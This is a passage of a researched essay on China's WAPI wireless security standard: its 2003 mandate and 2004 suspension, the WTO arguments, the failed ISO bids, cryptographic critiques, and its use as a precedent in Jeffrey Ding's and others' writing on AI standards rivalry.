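# China's WAPI wireless security standard and its use as a precedent for rivalry over AI standards

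## The WAPI mandate and its suspension, 2001 to 2004

WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure) is a Chinese national standard for securing wireless local area networks (Wi-Fi). The Chinese government made it compulsory in late 2003 and suspended the requirement in April 2004, before the final deadline for compliance. Researchers studying rivalry over AI standards cite the case because it is an early, well-documented attempt by China to use the size of its home market against an established foreign standard. Kennedy and Suttmeier (2008), in *Standards, Stakeholders, and Innovation*, date the rapid growth of international interest in Chinese standard-setting to the WAPI announcement.

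### Standards and the installed base

A technical standard is an agreed specification that manufacturers use to build products or inspectors use to judge them. Many standards set a level of safety or quality. A standard for bicycle helmets, for example, states how hard a blow the helmet must absorb, and the helmet protects its owner equally well whatever other people buy. A compatibility standard lets products from different makers work together, so that one company's laptop can join a network run through another company's router. It therefore becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, an effect economists call a network externality.

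This makes an incumbent standard's installed base, the devices already in use that follow it, a strong defence against rivals. A buyer who switches alone to an incompatible standard can no longer connect to other people's devices. Gao (2008), in *WAPI*, a case study based partly on interviews with Chinese officials and engineers, gives an example from within Wi-Fi. The version called 802.11a was about five times as fast as 802.11b, but it used a different radio band and could not work with 802.11b equipment. Gao attributes its failure to this incompatibility. In 2003 a third version, 802.11g, matched the speed of 802.11a and worked with 802.11b devices.

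Wi-Fi's specifications come from the 802.11 working group of the IEEE, an international association of engineers. They are voluntary and became the de facto standard because manufacturers and buyers adopted them. A mandatory standard is one that products must legally meet before anyone may make, import or sell them. A government that imposes one can cancel the advantage of an installed base inside its own borders, because buyers there no longer have a choice, but it still needs someone to make the compliant equipment.

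### A broken security scheme and a Chinese replacement

China could cite a real security problem with Wi-Fi. The first Wi-Fi security scheme, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), was supposed to make a radio link about as private as a cable. It used weak 40-bit encryption, and everyone on a network shared a single key, which devices stored where software could access it. Cryptographers broke the scheme in 2001. An interim fix, Wi-Fi Protected Access, followed in 2003 but had its own flaws. The full replacement was 802.11i, an amendment to the Wi-Fi standard that used a much stronger cipher. The IEEE had planned to publish it in early 2004 but did not approve it until June of that year.

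The Chinese project began before any of these repairs existed. In June 2001 the Ministry of Information Industry published a plan for drafting wireless standards, arguing that security flaws were keeping businesses and government offices from using Wi-Fi. Two months later it set up a drafting group, the China Broadband Wireless Internet Protocol Standard Group (BWIPS). According to Gao, the ministry designed the group for 26 members, drawn from state-controlled research institutes and from manufacturers such as Founder, Huawei and Lenovo, and appointed two of its own officials as liaisons. By the end of 2002 BWIPS had first versions of two standards, which followed the IEEE's 802.11 closely but replaced its security protocol with WAPI.

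The Standardization Administration of China published both as national standards on 12 May 2003. Foreign companies spent the summer and autumn in talks with the Chinese agencies. On 23 November Nikolich, chair of the IEEE committee responsible for Wi-Fi, wrote to the head of the Standardization Administration. The letter, *IEEE 802 LMSC and SAC Standards GB15629.11 and GB 1529.1102* (Nikolich, 2003), conceded that 802.11 security was "not optimal" and warned that a compulsory WAPI would "unnecessarily fracture the world market". Gao reports that the IEEE promised to incorporate WAPI into 802.11i, but in the letter Nikolich offered only to share the 802.11i draft and to see whether it could meet China's concerns.

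Three days later the Standardization Administration and China's quality inspection agency issued a decree banning the production, import or sale in China of wireless network equipment that did not comply with the WAPI standards from 1 December 2003. When foreign companies protested that they needed time to study the technology, the two agencies granted a grace period until 1 June 2004.

### The licensing rule

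The decree restricted who could have the technology, and that restriction did more to provoke the dispute than the standard itself. The restriction was based on encryption regulations that China's State Council had adopted in 1999. As Cloutier and Cohen explain, these required government approval to make, use, sell, import or export anything containing encryption, with penalties from fines to criminal prosecution. Gao reports that Chinese officials classed the WAPI cipher as a state secret under these rules, and so would disclose it only to selected Chinese companies. Gao counts eleven, including Founder, Huawei and Lenovo, but press reports at the time, such as a *BusinessWeek* article by Edwards, Kerstetter and colleagues (2004), put the number at 24.

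A foreign manufacturer that wanted to sell in China had to sign a co-production agreement with one of these companies. The two partners would have to exchange design information to fit the secret cipher into a foreign chip, and many of the Chinese companies competed with the foreign applicant. The Chinese companies did not have to grant a licence, so they could refuse or demand a very high price. eWEEK's *Chinas Wi-Fi Security Stance Ruffling Feathers* (2003) reported that the rule covered every Wi-Fi chip or system imported into China or made there for domestic use. It also reported that non-Chinese chipmakers had received no details of the algorithm, although Intel said it was reviewing a copy of the specification.

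If the Standardization Administration had published the cipher, foreign chipmakers would have faced only the cost of a second product line for one large country. Nikolich complained about this cost, and it was serious, but companies could calculate it. Because the cipher was not published, chipmakers also risked losing their designs, and their executives talked about this risk instead. The chief executive of Broadcom, then the largest maker of Wi-Fi chips, told Reuters in January 2004 that the company might stay out of China altogether if it had to use the Chinese scheme to sell there, because of the risk to its intellectual property. Edwards and colleagues pointed out that Intel had a particular reason to worry, since its Centrino line combined the Wi-Fi transmitter with a microprocessor and a partner might learn about both.

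China also had a recent precedent in mobile phones. In the late 1990s, foreign companies made nearly all the mobile phones sold in the country. The government then licensed local manufacturers and closed the market to new foreign entrants, but Samsung and LG got in by sharing technology with Chinese partners. By 2004, Chinese companies were making tens of millions of handsets a year, many for export.

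The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry group that certifies Wi-Fi products, joined the dispute in January. *Wi-Fi Leaders Want to Zap Beijing's WAPI* (Mark, 2004) reported in late February that the group was threatening to "consider" suspending chip sales to China; Gao describes a firmer threat by its chairman to stop all shipments after 1 June. Intel announced on 10 March that it would not comply, and Broadcom and Texas Instruments also said they would stop selling the affected products. A ministry official told Gao that the Chinese side had asked Intel for royalties that the company found too high, so price mattered as well as secrecy.

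It is uncertain how long this front would have held. Wi-Fi chips were a small part of Intel's sales, but Broadcom and the smaller Atheros depended on them. An Atheros vice-president told *BusinessWeek* that "telling customers they can't have things isn't good for business."

### The argument in trade law

China had joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, and American industry groups argued that the WAPI rule broke China's new obligations. Cromer, a Duke University law student, wrote the fullest legal analysis from the period, *China's WAPI Policy* (2005), and concluded that the policy was probably unlawful but that one defence might have succeeded.

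The main text, the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, applies to a "technical regulation", meaning a compulsory rule that sets characteristics for an identifiable group of products. The WAPI decree clearly met that definition. Under the agreement, governments must base their regulations on the relevant international standard where one exists, unless that standard would be an "ineffective or inappropriate" means of reaching a legitimate objective, such as national security. Even then, the regulation may not restrict trade more than the objective requires.

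Cromer treats Wi-Fi as the relevant international standard, and Nikolich's letter supports this: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC had published 802.11 as a joint standard in 1999. But the 1999 text relied on WEP, and 802.11i, which was meant to fix WEP's weakness, was still a draft when China issued its decree. Cromer suggests that a complainant could have shown that the rest of the world considered Wi-Fi secure enough. That would have been awkward to argue in 2003, because the IEEE's own committee chair had conceded the weakness in writing. China's position was stronger than American lobbyists acknowledged, at least on whether it had to accept the existing international standard.

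China's case was much weaker on the licensing rule. The WTO's national treatment principle requires a government to treat imported products no less favourably than like domestic ones. The Chinese government gave the cipher to selected Chinese companies, while foreign companies had to bargain for it with rivals. Cromer points out that the government could have pursued the same security aim by licensing WAPI directly, on equal terms, to any manufacturer that asked. This objection would hold even if WAPI were the better technology and a mandate were justified.

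BWIPS defended the mandate on grounds of sovereignty, maintaining that a country may set its own security standard for its own market and that foreign companies unwilling to follow Chinese decrees could stay out. The Chinese side replied to the Wi-Fi Alliance that its failure to fix serious flaws in time had held back the market and left China to develop a remedy. Chinese officials also argued that a single national standard would spare users confusion. Behind this argument was a fear of spying, which made them unwilling to depend on foreign suppliers for encryption. These arguments were plausible, since WEP was broken and the IEEE's replacement was repeatedly delayed. They explain why China might ban WEP and write something better. They do not explain as well why a foreign chipmaker could obtain WAPI only from a competitor, unless one accepts that a cipher for consumer laptops had to remain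 a state secret.

For that last step, China could have invoked the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's basic treaty on goods. The exception lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, and this wording fits a secret cipher well. No WTO ruling had interpreted the exception when Cromer wrote, and she thought China might have prevailed by claiming to be the sole judge of its own security. Practitioners disagreed too. Alan Wolff, a trade lawyer at Dewey Ballantine, told *BusinessWeek* that the forced technology transfer could be illegal, while Joseph Simone of Baker & McKenzie in Hong Kong called national security "an even bigger trump card".

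No WTO panel ever decided the question. The chipmakers wanted to sell in China, so they were reluctant to antagonise its government and preferred to work behind the scenes. The Office of the United States Trade Representative filed the first US WTO case against China on 18 March 2004, but it concerned tax refunds for Chinese-made chips rather than WAPI. At the end of that month, members of Congress asked President Bush to take WAPI to the WTO as well. The two governments settled the WAPI dispute three weeks later.

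### The March letter and the April agreement

At the start of 2004, American business groups complained to their government about the WAPI mandate and accused China of techno-nationalism, the treatment of technology as an instrument of national wealth and security. In early March, Commerce Secretary Donald Evans, Secretary of State Colin Powell and Trade Representative Robert Zoellick signed a joint letter to Vice Premiers Wu Yi and Zeng Peiyan. An industry lobbyist quoted in RCR Wireless's *Bush throws down gauntlet on China Wi-Fi standard* called the involvement of three such senior officials "rare, if not unprecedented".

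*Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (Rollins, 2004), a presentation for the Information Technology Industry Council, reproduced a passage from the letter. The three officials wrote that China would be the only country to mandate a specific encryption standard for general consumer use, and that the standard would cut Chinese products off from the world market. They were "particularly concerned" about compulsory joint ventures and technology transfer, which they described as apparently inconsistent with China's WTO commitments. The diplomatic complaint therefore centred on the same issue as the commercial one. Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, went to Beijing in early April, and Vice President Dick Cheney raised WAPI with Chinese officials the same month.

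The settlement came on 21 April 2004 in Washington, at the annual meeting of the Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade, a standing forum of the two governments. The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004) records three Chinese commitments on WAPI. China would suspend indefinitely its plan to make the standard mandatory, work to revise the standard in light of comments from Chinese and foreign firms, and take part in international standards bodies on wireless encryption. The commitments did not oblige China to withdraw WAPI as a national standard. BWIPS said the next day that the standard was not cancelled and that China would implement it in a new way.

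Gao states that in return the United States promised to ease export restrictions on some high-technology products and to support China's bid for "market economy status". Exporters from countries without that status face more anti-dumping cases and higher duties. The Trade Representative's fact sheet mentions no such exchange. The claim may stem from two measures described in a companion sheet on the Commerce Department's share of the talks, also titled *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004). The sheet announces a joint working group to identify the steps China would still have to take under American law to gain market economy status, and repeats that China does not yet qualify. It also announces an understanding about visits to check that Chinese buyers use sensitive American goods as declared, with the expectation that this will allow more high-technology exports. It connects neither measure to WAPI.

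A week later, the two American chairmen of the meeting described market economy status as a means of pressure, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of support. Evans, in *Statement from Commerce Secretary Donald L. Evans*, called it the tool for pressing China to reform its labour standards. Zoellick, in remarks published by the Office of the United States Trade Representative, called it "significant leverage" that the government planned to use.

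The evidence is stronger for the export half of Gao's claim. Berniker (2004), in *China Bends on Wireless Encryption, Continues Chip Tax*, reported from Beijing that the wider trade agreement had led the Bush administration to reconsider its ban on exports with potential military uses. The deal may also have included unwritten favours. The newsletter WTTL (2004) reported that the administration waited until a week after Wu Yi had delivered China's concessions to announce that it was rejecting a formal complaint about Chinese labour practices. The documents support the view that both sides got things they wanted from a package deal, but they do not show that the United States made a specific concession in return for WAPI's suspension.

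### Why China retreated

Segal, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, treats the episode as a model of successful pressure, in which companies refused to comply and the March letter implicitly threatened a WTO case. Within weeks of the event, Updegrove (2004), a lawyer who specialises in standards, asked in *Breaking Down Trade Barriers* whether China had really yielded to the American government, and suggested that the chipmakers may have been more persuasive. China had many Centrino laptops in use, all built for Wi-Fi, and imported 85 per cent of the semiconductors for its wireless devices, which left it more exposed than any other country to its own deadline, then six weeks away.

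Several Chinese computer makers applied for WAPI certification in April 2004, but only Founder obtained it, for a chip, an access point and a laptop. Two ministry officials told Gao that Founder's access points did not work with existing Wi-Fi equipment and cost too much to produce. Gao concludes that the access points had "no market value at all" and that China had no qualified WAPI product to replace Wi-Fi. A ban on 1 June would have left Chinese buyers with almost no new wireless equipment to buy.

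The boycott put pressure on China because Founder's chips were not a cheap, compatible substitute. If they had been, Intel's refusal to sell would have handed the market to the licensed Chinese companies, as American executives had feared from the start. Some delay was therefore likely whatever Washington did. In early March, an analyst quoted in IT World Canada's *US gov't voices opposition to China's WLAN standard* already expected the Chinese side to compromise before the deadline.

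A shortage of products would explain a postponement, but China gave up the deadline altogether and agreed to revise the standard with foreign comments. Those terms seem to be the result of American pressure. The United States had gone further against China's chip tax, filing a formal WTO complaint, but the tax was working as intended and China conceded nothing on it at the April meeting. China later settled that dispute through diplomacy too. Pressure seems to have worked faster where the Chinese policy was already in trouble.

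Some of WAPI's problems were domestic. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *China's Technology Standards Policy Workshop Report* (2006), a summary of a meeting of Chinese and American specialists in Beijing, includes the judgement that WAPI might have survived as a national standard if Chinese industry had not opposed it. In April 2004, a manager at the Chinese arm of the telecoms company UTStarcom told Berniker that officials had realised domestic companies needed more time before any new standard was ready for the market.

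## The failed ISO bid and what became of WAPI, 2004 to the present

In July 2004, three months after suspending the mandate, China applied to ISO and the IEC to adopt WAPI as an international standard. National standards bodies vote on such proposals in the two organizations' joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 6 handles network standards. The IEEE had approved 802.11i in June and also submitted it to SC 6, so the national bodies had to judge two ways of securing the same radio link.

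ISO approval would have brought WAPI prestige and, because WTO rules favour international standards, made a new WAPI mandate easier to defend under trade law. At a later meeting, IEEE engineers agreed that their own standards needed "international" status to gain the protection of trade treaties, and that some countries did not regard IEEE approval as enough (Myles 2011, *Minutes of JTC1 ad hoc in Atlanta in Nov 11*).

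### How the two designs work

One part of WAPI checks identities and establishes encryption keys, and another encrypts the traffic. A connection involves the user's device, the access point and a central authentication server that the other two trust. The device and the access point each hold a certificate, a signed digital document that ties a name to a public key. Anyone may see the public key, but only the certificate's owner should have the matching private key, which can sign messages and decrypt whatever was encrypted with the public key.

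In *Security Analysis of the Authentication Modules of Chinese WLAN Standard*, Li, Ma and Moon describe the authentication and key-agreement sequence in the 2003 version of WAPI. The access point asks the device to authenticate, and the device replies with its certificate and the time of its request. The access point adds its own certificate, signs the combined message and forwards it to the server. The server checks the signature and both certificates, then returns a signed result for the access point and the device. If both certificates are valid, the device picks a random number r₁ and the access point picks r₂. Each encrypts its number with the other's public key and sends it. Both then combine the numbers bit by bit to get the same key, K = r₁ ⊕ r₂.

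From then on, the two machines encrypt their traffic with SMS4, a block cipher, which scrambles data in fixed-size blocks using a secret key. According to Ellinger's 2006 slide presentation *Ethernet*, SMS4 uses 128-bit blocks and a 128-bit key and scrambles each block in 32 rounds.

802.11i is broadly similar. The device first proves its identity to an authentication server through 802.1X, a framework that accepts many methods, including certificates and passwords. On a home network, a shared password replaces the server. Either way, the device and the access point then share a master key. They exchange four messages, in which each side contributes a random number and proves that it has the master key without revealing it. Both compute a session key from the master key, the two random numbers and their hardware addresses. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a block cipher that also uses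 128-bit blocks, then encrypts the traffic.

The main difference in the identity check is that WAPI prescribes one certificate method, while 802.11i lets the network's owner choose. Chinese critics objected that some of the permitted methods were weak. IEEE engineers answered that no single technique would suit the whole market (Turner, 2005, *JTC1 SC6 Ad Hoc Meeting Plenary Minutes July 2005*).

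WAPI uses elliptic curves, a mathematical basis for public-key cryptography, for signatures and key agreement. Once the device and the access point share a key, WAPI encrypts the data with SMS4, which is a symmetric cipher like AES, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts. WAPI's supporters often said that elliptic curves made it stronger, and Gao calls it more advanced than AES for this reason. This comparison is mistaken because the counterpart of AES in WAPI is SMS4. The elliptic curves should be compared with the public-key methods that an 802.11i network can use to authenticate a device.

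### What cryptographers found

The version of WAPI that China made compulsory in 2003 had serious flaws of its own. Li and colleagues describe an attack in which someone obtains a certificate with their own name but the victim's public key, which was possible because many certificate issuers did not check that an applicant held the private key. By relaying messages, the attacker could then cause the access point to misidentify the holder of its shared key as the attacker instead of the victim. A thief who stole a device's private key could also impersonate the access point to that device. Anyone with a copy of a legitimate user's certificate could pass the identity check, and the network might bill the wrong person.

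A Chinese standards committee revised the scheme in March 2004. The access point now had to start the key agreement and sign its message, and both sides derived the session key by hashing, a one-way computation that hides its inputs. Li and colleagues offered a proof that the revised exchange was secure if the underlying encryption was strong. They acknowledged that the exchange lacked forward secrecy, so an attacker who later obtained both private keys could decrypt recorded traffic. In *Security Analysis of WAPI Authentication and Key Exchange Protocol*, Wu, Zhang and Wang (2007) also found flaws in WAPI's key exchange and proposed a repaired version.

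*A Security Analysis of WAI* (Harkins, 2010) examined a later version, in which the two sides agreed on a key through a signed Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side sends a public value, and both can compute the same secret from what they receive. Harkins accepted that the exchange authenticated both sides and kept the key secret. But neither side confirmed to the other that it had computed the right key, and the server accepted unauthenticated requests, so an attacker could flood it with work.

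The most practical problem was in WAPI's password mode. An eavesdropper who recorded one connection could test password guesses offline. Each guess took three hash computations, while 802.11i required 8,192, about 2,700 times as many. Harkins worked for Aruba Networks, a Wi-Fi equipment maker with an interest in the outcome, but anyone with the specification can check the hash counts. He considered several of the other faults trivial to fix.

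The SMS4 cipher has fared better than the protocols around it. In June 2006 the Berkeley cryptographer David Wagner wrote to a cryptography mailing list that hardly any specialists had studied the cipher, while AES had received intense scrutiny. He also warned in the post, *Chinese WAPI protocol?* (Wagner, 2006), that an attacker might trick a card supporting both standards into using the weaker one. Cryptographers have since published attacks on shortened versions of the cipher, including one with 22 of the 32 rounds, but these do not break the full version.

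### From Orlando to the ballot

SC 6 first took up the two proposals in Orlando, Florida, in November 2004. The United States refused visas to three of the five Chinese representatives, all of them wireless specialists. China's Standardization Administration accused the American government of conspiring with the IEEE, and the delegates agreed to hold a special session for the technical experts. By the time that session opened in Frankfurt in February 2005, the organisers had taken WAPI off the agenda on procedural grounds. The Chinese delegation walked out and went home.

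China's complaint of unfair treatment is strongest for these months. Visa refusals kept most of its technical team from one meeting, and it then lost its place on the agenda of the meeting called to make up for that. The charge of conspiracy is weaker, because ordinary visa policy may explain the refusals. Chinese engineers still had difficulty getting American visas years later, as a participant complained in McCann (2012), *Minutes of the IEEE P802.11 Full Working Group*. A further ISO meeting in May 2005 also corrected the agenda decision by agreeing to evaluate WAPI alongside 802.11i.

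In August, experts from BWIPS, the Chinese drafting group, met IEEE representatives in Beijing to try to merge the designs. The IEEE side wanted a single amendment to the existing Wi-Fi standard. Its engineers reasoned that WAPI and 802.11i both altered that standard, so their editing instructions would conflict if ISO approved both. Rival mobile phone systems could coexist, they said, because each was complete in itself. They suggested taking one text as the baseline and adding parts of the other. Turner also recorded their complaint that WAPI was missing details companies would need to build a merged design. The talks failed, and BWIPS later called the IEEE's attitude condescending.

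The two sides continued to disagree about whether WAPI was an amendment. Myles (2013) reported in *Minutes of JTC1 standing committee in Vancouver in January 2013* that the Chinese and Swiss national bodies regarded it as a separate standard. On that view, ISO could have approved both, and the IEEE had no special claim to supervise the work.

In October 2005, both proposals went to a five-month ballot in which national bodies could approve either one, both or neither. In November, IEEE participants discussed which members might vote and noted that "We need to get enough members to block" (Sood and Eastlake, 2005, *IEEE 802.11 Ad Hoc on JTC1/SC6 Meeting Minutes*). They also complained that China had bypassed the usual ISO process. At the same session, they voted 15 to 0 to extend a study group that was waiting for requests from SC 6, partly to show China that they were still open to cooperation.

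China also campaigned. Before the end-of-year holidays, it sent a rebuttal of about 110 pages to the national bodies, but not to the American side, and invited representatives of countries other than the United States to Beijing. The IEEE's response included plans to decide who would lobby each national body (Turner, 2006, *JTC1 SC6 Ad Hoc Meeting Interim Minutes January 2006*). Many of these bodies had already borrowed IEEE text for their objections to WAPI, although some were uncomfortable with the text's aggressive language.

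### The vote and the appeals

The ballot closed on 7 March 2006. By Gao's count, 8 of the 30 countries voting on WAPI supported it, while 24 of the 31 voting on 802.11i supported that standard. But Redmond Channel Partner's *China's Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected* cited a trade newspaper's figures of 22 per cent support for WAPI and 86 per cent for 802.11i, and China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* put WAPI's support at 8 of 25 members. The counts may treat abstentions or membership classes differently, but WAPI lost heavily in all of them.

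Opponents of WAPI gave three main reasons. China had kept SMS4 secret until January 2006, so for the first half of the ballot only a small Chinese circle could check it for a backdoor. After it was published, specialists had only about two months to study the new cipher. Members also objected that WAPI's development had been relatively closed. The IEEE, by contrast, told voters that contributors from about 30 countries had worked on 802.11i and that anyone could implement it.

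The third objection was that WAPI was incompatible with 802.11i and earlier Wi-Fi security, while 802.11i worked with existing equipment. The IEEE estimated that more than 200 million devices could already use 802.11i and that buyers were adding over 275,000 Wi-Fi devices a day. A country that voted for WAPI alone would have been choosing a system that almost no products supported. This objection would have applied even if WAPI's cipher had been public from the start.

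China called the ballot unjust and appealed in April and May. It accused the IEEE of organising a conspiracy, insulting China and using intimidation and threats. Some other ISO members confirmed that the IEEE had lobbied intensely, but China was lobbying the same voters. The IEEE's minutes support part of the complaint, since they show an organised effort to defeat WAPI. They contain no sign of threats, however, and China's public accusations did not identify specific acts of intimidation.

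BWIPS also argued that 802.11i was immature, full of errors and still dependent on the old Wi-Fi algorithm. The last point was partly right, because 802.11i included a transitional method, TKIP, that reused WEP's cipher so that owners of old equipment could improve their security without replacing it. The mandatory method used AES instead. IEEE engineers knew that TKIP left 802.11i open to this criticism, and Sood and Eastlake recorded that they wanted to "re-direct that argument".

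National bodies met in Prague in June to review the result. The IEEE again offered to harmonise the two designs. Most members favoured this, with 802.11i as the foundation, and some thought parts of WAPI could be useful additions. The Chinese delegation accused the IEEE of manipulating the vote and walked out again. ISO and the IEC dismissed the appeals, and ISO/IEC (2006) published 802.11i as an amendment to the international Wi-Fi standard.

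The IEEE's offer would have given Chinese engineers a way to get their ideas into products worldwide. It would also have put WAPI under the control of the organisation whose standard it was meant to replace, and left China without a standard of its own.

### Procurement and phones

China had already begun to create demand for WAPI at home. On 30 December 2005 three ministries instructed government buyers to prioritize domestic wireless technology. Chinese officials considered this compatible with WTO rules because China had made no WTO commitments on government procurement. A Huawei executive told Gao that an earlier policy of using a Chinese version of the Linux operating system in government offices had encouraged the approach.

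In March 2006, with the ministry's backing, 22 Chinese organisations formed the WAPI Alliance to bring more compliant products to market. Its members included telecoms operators and manufacturers. China also signalled that foreign companies could now license the technology, which removed the restriction that had caused much of the trouble in 2003. The leading foreign Wi-Fi companies, however, had little interest in joining.

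Cao Jun, chief executive of WAPI's developer, IWNComm, predicted that more than half of new wireless products would support the standard by the end of 2006. An analyst quoted in Government Technology's *China Forges Ahead With Homegrown WAPI Standard Instead of Wi-Fi* doubted this. He or she expected most manufacturers to follow the global standard for economies of scale and perhaps offer special products to the Chinese government. The analyst's forecast proved more accurate, as the procurement preference seemed to have had little effect outside government by early 2007.

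The ministry had more leverage over phones, because none could be sold in China without its certification. For several years it refused to certify phones with Wi-Fi. In 2009 it began certifying them if they also supported WAPI. Apple released its first iPhone in China without Wi-Fi, and in 2010 Chinese regulators approved an Apple phone that supported both Wi-Fi and WAPI.

Unlike the 2003 mandate, this rule got foreign companies to comply. It let manufacturers add WAPI to phones that still worked on every ordinary Wi-Fi network, so buyers gave up nothing. For the same reason, the number of WAPI phones is a poor measure of how many people used WAPI. China's three mobile operators also had to support it, but users rarely connected through it.

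### The second ISO bid

China returned to SC 6 in 2009 and proposed WAPI as an "alternative security mechanism". The proposal cited research on Wi-Fi's vulnerability, but IEEE 802 (2009), the committee responsible for Wi-Fi, replied in a letter that November that the evidence did not support the claim. One paper concerned access points with WEP or no security, and assumed that newer protection was safe. Two others described attacks on TKIP, which engineers had designed in 2003 to last about five years. The committee said there were no known attacks on the mandatory security methods, and renewed its invitation to bring WAPI into the IEEE. That statement held until 2017, when researchers disclosed KRACK, an attack on the 802.11i handshake. Manufacturers fixed the flaw with software updates.

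The new draft met some of the earlier objections. It offered AES alongside SMS4 and used a common international certificate format, according to IEEE 802.11 (2010). The project passed its first ballot with support from China, South Korea, the Czech Republic, Switzerland and Kenya, despite opposition from the United States and Britain. Talks on the voters' comments did not start until June 2011.

By 9 November the American side had proposed a compromise that removed the criticisms of 802.11 from the text, and IEEE participants found it acceptable. Myles recorded that nobody was arguing for WAPI to stop, although the case for it had become much weaker. A last conference call was due on 21 November. These minutes show the project still under discussion, so China more likely withdrew the proposal later in November than in October, the date some accounts give. By mid-January 2012, McCann's minutes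 confirmed that SC 6 had removed WAPI from its programme.

China did not explain why it gave up. Its opponents seemed ready by then to let the project continue, so a simple defeat in committee is an unlikely explanation. The compromise would have left WAPI as an optional duplicate of a working standard, and Chinese officials may have decided that this was not worth more effort.

IEEE engineers feared that WAPI would be revived. In January 2013 Myles noted that a new national engineering laboratory in Xi'an would promote WAPI's security technology abroad, apparently to IWNComm's benefit. The engineers had also become less keen on their own offer to include WAPI in Wi-Fi, because an IEEE group was developing a certificate-based key exchange that would provide one of WAPI's main features.

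### SM4 and WAPI today

SMS4 achieved the international recognition that WAPI did not. Renamed SM4, it became a Chinese national standard in 2016. *The SM4 Block Cipher Algorithm And Its Modes Of Operations*, a draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, gave foreign developers a full description in English. In 2021, ISO and the IEC added SM4 to their international standard for block ciphers, which already included AES and several others. Approving SM4 therefore did not require any country to abandon equipment or choose between rival networks. Cryptographers had also been able to examine the cipher for fifteen years by 2021.

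WAPI's present use in China is harder to establish. TechTarget's *WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure)*, last updated in April 2012, said the standard was still used in Chinese telecoms, particularly among government agencies and contractors. A later, undated entry, TechTarget's *WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure WAPI*, still describes it as a working standard, best suited to places that need high security, but gives no adoption figures. The available evidence is consistent with WAPI being used mainly in government and state-linked networks, and little by the general public.

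IWNComm, the company behind WAPI, kept a role in international standards work. Nikolich's (2017) *Invitation to attend IEEE 802 March 2017 Plenary Session*, written to the Chinese committee that follows SC 6, went to a recipient with an IWNComm address. China has also continued to contest new versions of Wi-Fi. IEEE 802.11's *Closing report of the IEEE 802 JTC1 SC is not dull* records that China, Germany, Sweden and Finland voted against the 802.11ax amendment, sold as Wi-Fi 6. The amendment passed. In 2022 SC 6 approved the 2020 edition of the Wi-Fi standard, and Harkins's (2022) *Proposed Resolution of CN Comments* contains draft IEEE replies to China's comments on that edition.

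## How WAPI became a lesson about techno-nationalism, and Jeffrey Ding's use of it

American business groups used the word techno-nationalism in 2004 to accuse China of unfair trade. Scholars then used it to explain the WAPI mandate and drew different lessons from its failure. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies and translates Chinese writing on AI, later brought some of their work into the debate over AI standards. In a 2021 essay on China's influence over digital standards, he relies on two studies by scholars who had followed the WAPI case. He does not mention WAPI itself in that essay, in his 2018 report on Chinese AI strategy or in a 2018 article on AI standards.

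### Techno-nationalism and techno-globalism

Techno-nationalism is the policy of trying to develop technology under national control. A techno-nationalist government might shut out foreign suppliers, subsidise domestic ones or write standards that favour its own companies. Analysts also use the word for treating the nation-state as the main unit for understanding technology, as people do when they ask whether China or the United States is "winning" in AI.

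The rival view, techno-globalism, is that technology advances mainly through companies, researchers and supply chains that cross borders. In its extreme form it implies that geography no longer matters, which is easy to refute. Ding has argued for a more realistic version to counter talk of an AI arms race. He discusses both views in a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*.

Wi-Fi could support either view. A techno-globalist could argue that 802.11i is no country's national standard because an international group of engineers developed it. Chinese officials could answer that a few American companies, with Washington's backing, were able to threaten China's supply of wireless equipment.

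### Three lessons from the same events

Yao and Suttmeier published *China's Post-WTO Technology Policy* on 1 May 2004, ten days after China agreed to suspend the mandate. They described a new techno-nationalism that works through globalisation. A government of the older kind tries to keep foreign technology out and replace it. China had just joined the WTO and depended on exports, so it looked for national advantage inside the trading system. Suttmeier returned to the idea in a 2005 article, *A New Technonationalism?*

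WAPI fits this description fairly well. The licensing rule would have let foreign chipmakers stay in the Chinese market only if they worked with Chinese partners, and China took the standard to ISO within three months of suspending the mandate. The lesson is that a defeat like the one in April 2004 would not end China's efforts, because its strategy also included international committees.

Kennedy gave governments a smaller role. In *The Political Economy of Standards Coalitions* (2006), he explained standards disputes as contests between coalitions that cross national lines. On this reading, WAPI was weak because its coalition was narrow. A ministry, a drafting group and a few licensed companies promoted it, while many other Chinese companies had commercial reasons to stay with Wi-Fi. His account implies that the way to predict whether a Chinese standard will succeed is to ask which companies,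 Chinese and foreign, will gain from it.

Gao's 2008 case study puts more weight on the companies already supplying the market. A latecomer needs their cooperation because they own much of the technology and their products make up the installed base. WAPI still needed a Wi-Fi radio, so its promoters needed the chipmakers they were antagonising.

Kennedy's and Gao's explanations are compatible, but they imply different outcomes if all of Chinese industry had supported WAPI. If the main problem was a narrow coalition, the standard's prospects would have been much better, but if it was the lack of cooperation from incumbents, Chinese buyers would still have faced a shortage of affordable equipment that worked with existing networks. Gao's explanation fits better with the evidence from 2004, when Founder's access points were neither affordable nor compatible with existing networks, and with WAPI's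 later spread to phones that also supported Wi-Fi.

### Ding's early work on AI standards

Ding began writing about AI standards as a researcher at Oxford. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) argued that ministries were competing for authority over Chinese AI policy, and that companies, universities and local governments were pursuing their own interests, contrary to the common picture of a single plan directed from the top.

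Ding used techno-nationalism in a narrow sense, for an approach that aggressively protects domestic companies from foreign competitors. His examples included China's restriction on moving data abroad and its preference for national standards in cloud computing, industrial software and big data that differ from international ones and may favour Chinese companies in their home market. The standards policy resembles WAPI, although he did not make the comparison.

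Ding also suggested that AI might be the first field in which China succeeded in setting international standards. As evidence of China's ambitions, he pointed to SC 42, the new international subcommittee for AI standards, which had a Huawei director as its chair and was to hold its first meeting in Beijing. Three months later, *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) gave a more qualified account. It reported that the American National Standards Institute had won the subcommittee's secretariat, which has an important guiding role, and described the chair and the meeting as "a consolation of sorts" for China.

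The article gives several reasons for the Chinese government's interest in standards:

- Companies with patents essential to a standard collect royalties when others build equipment that uses them.
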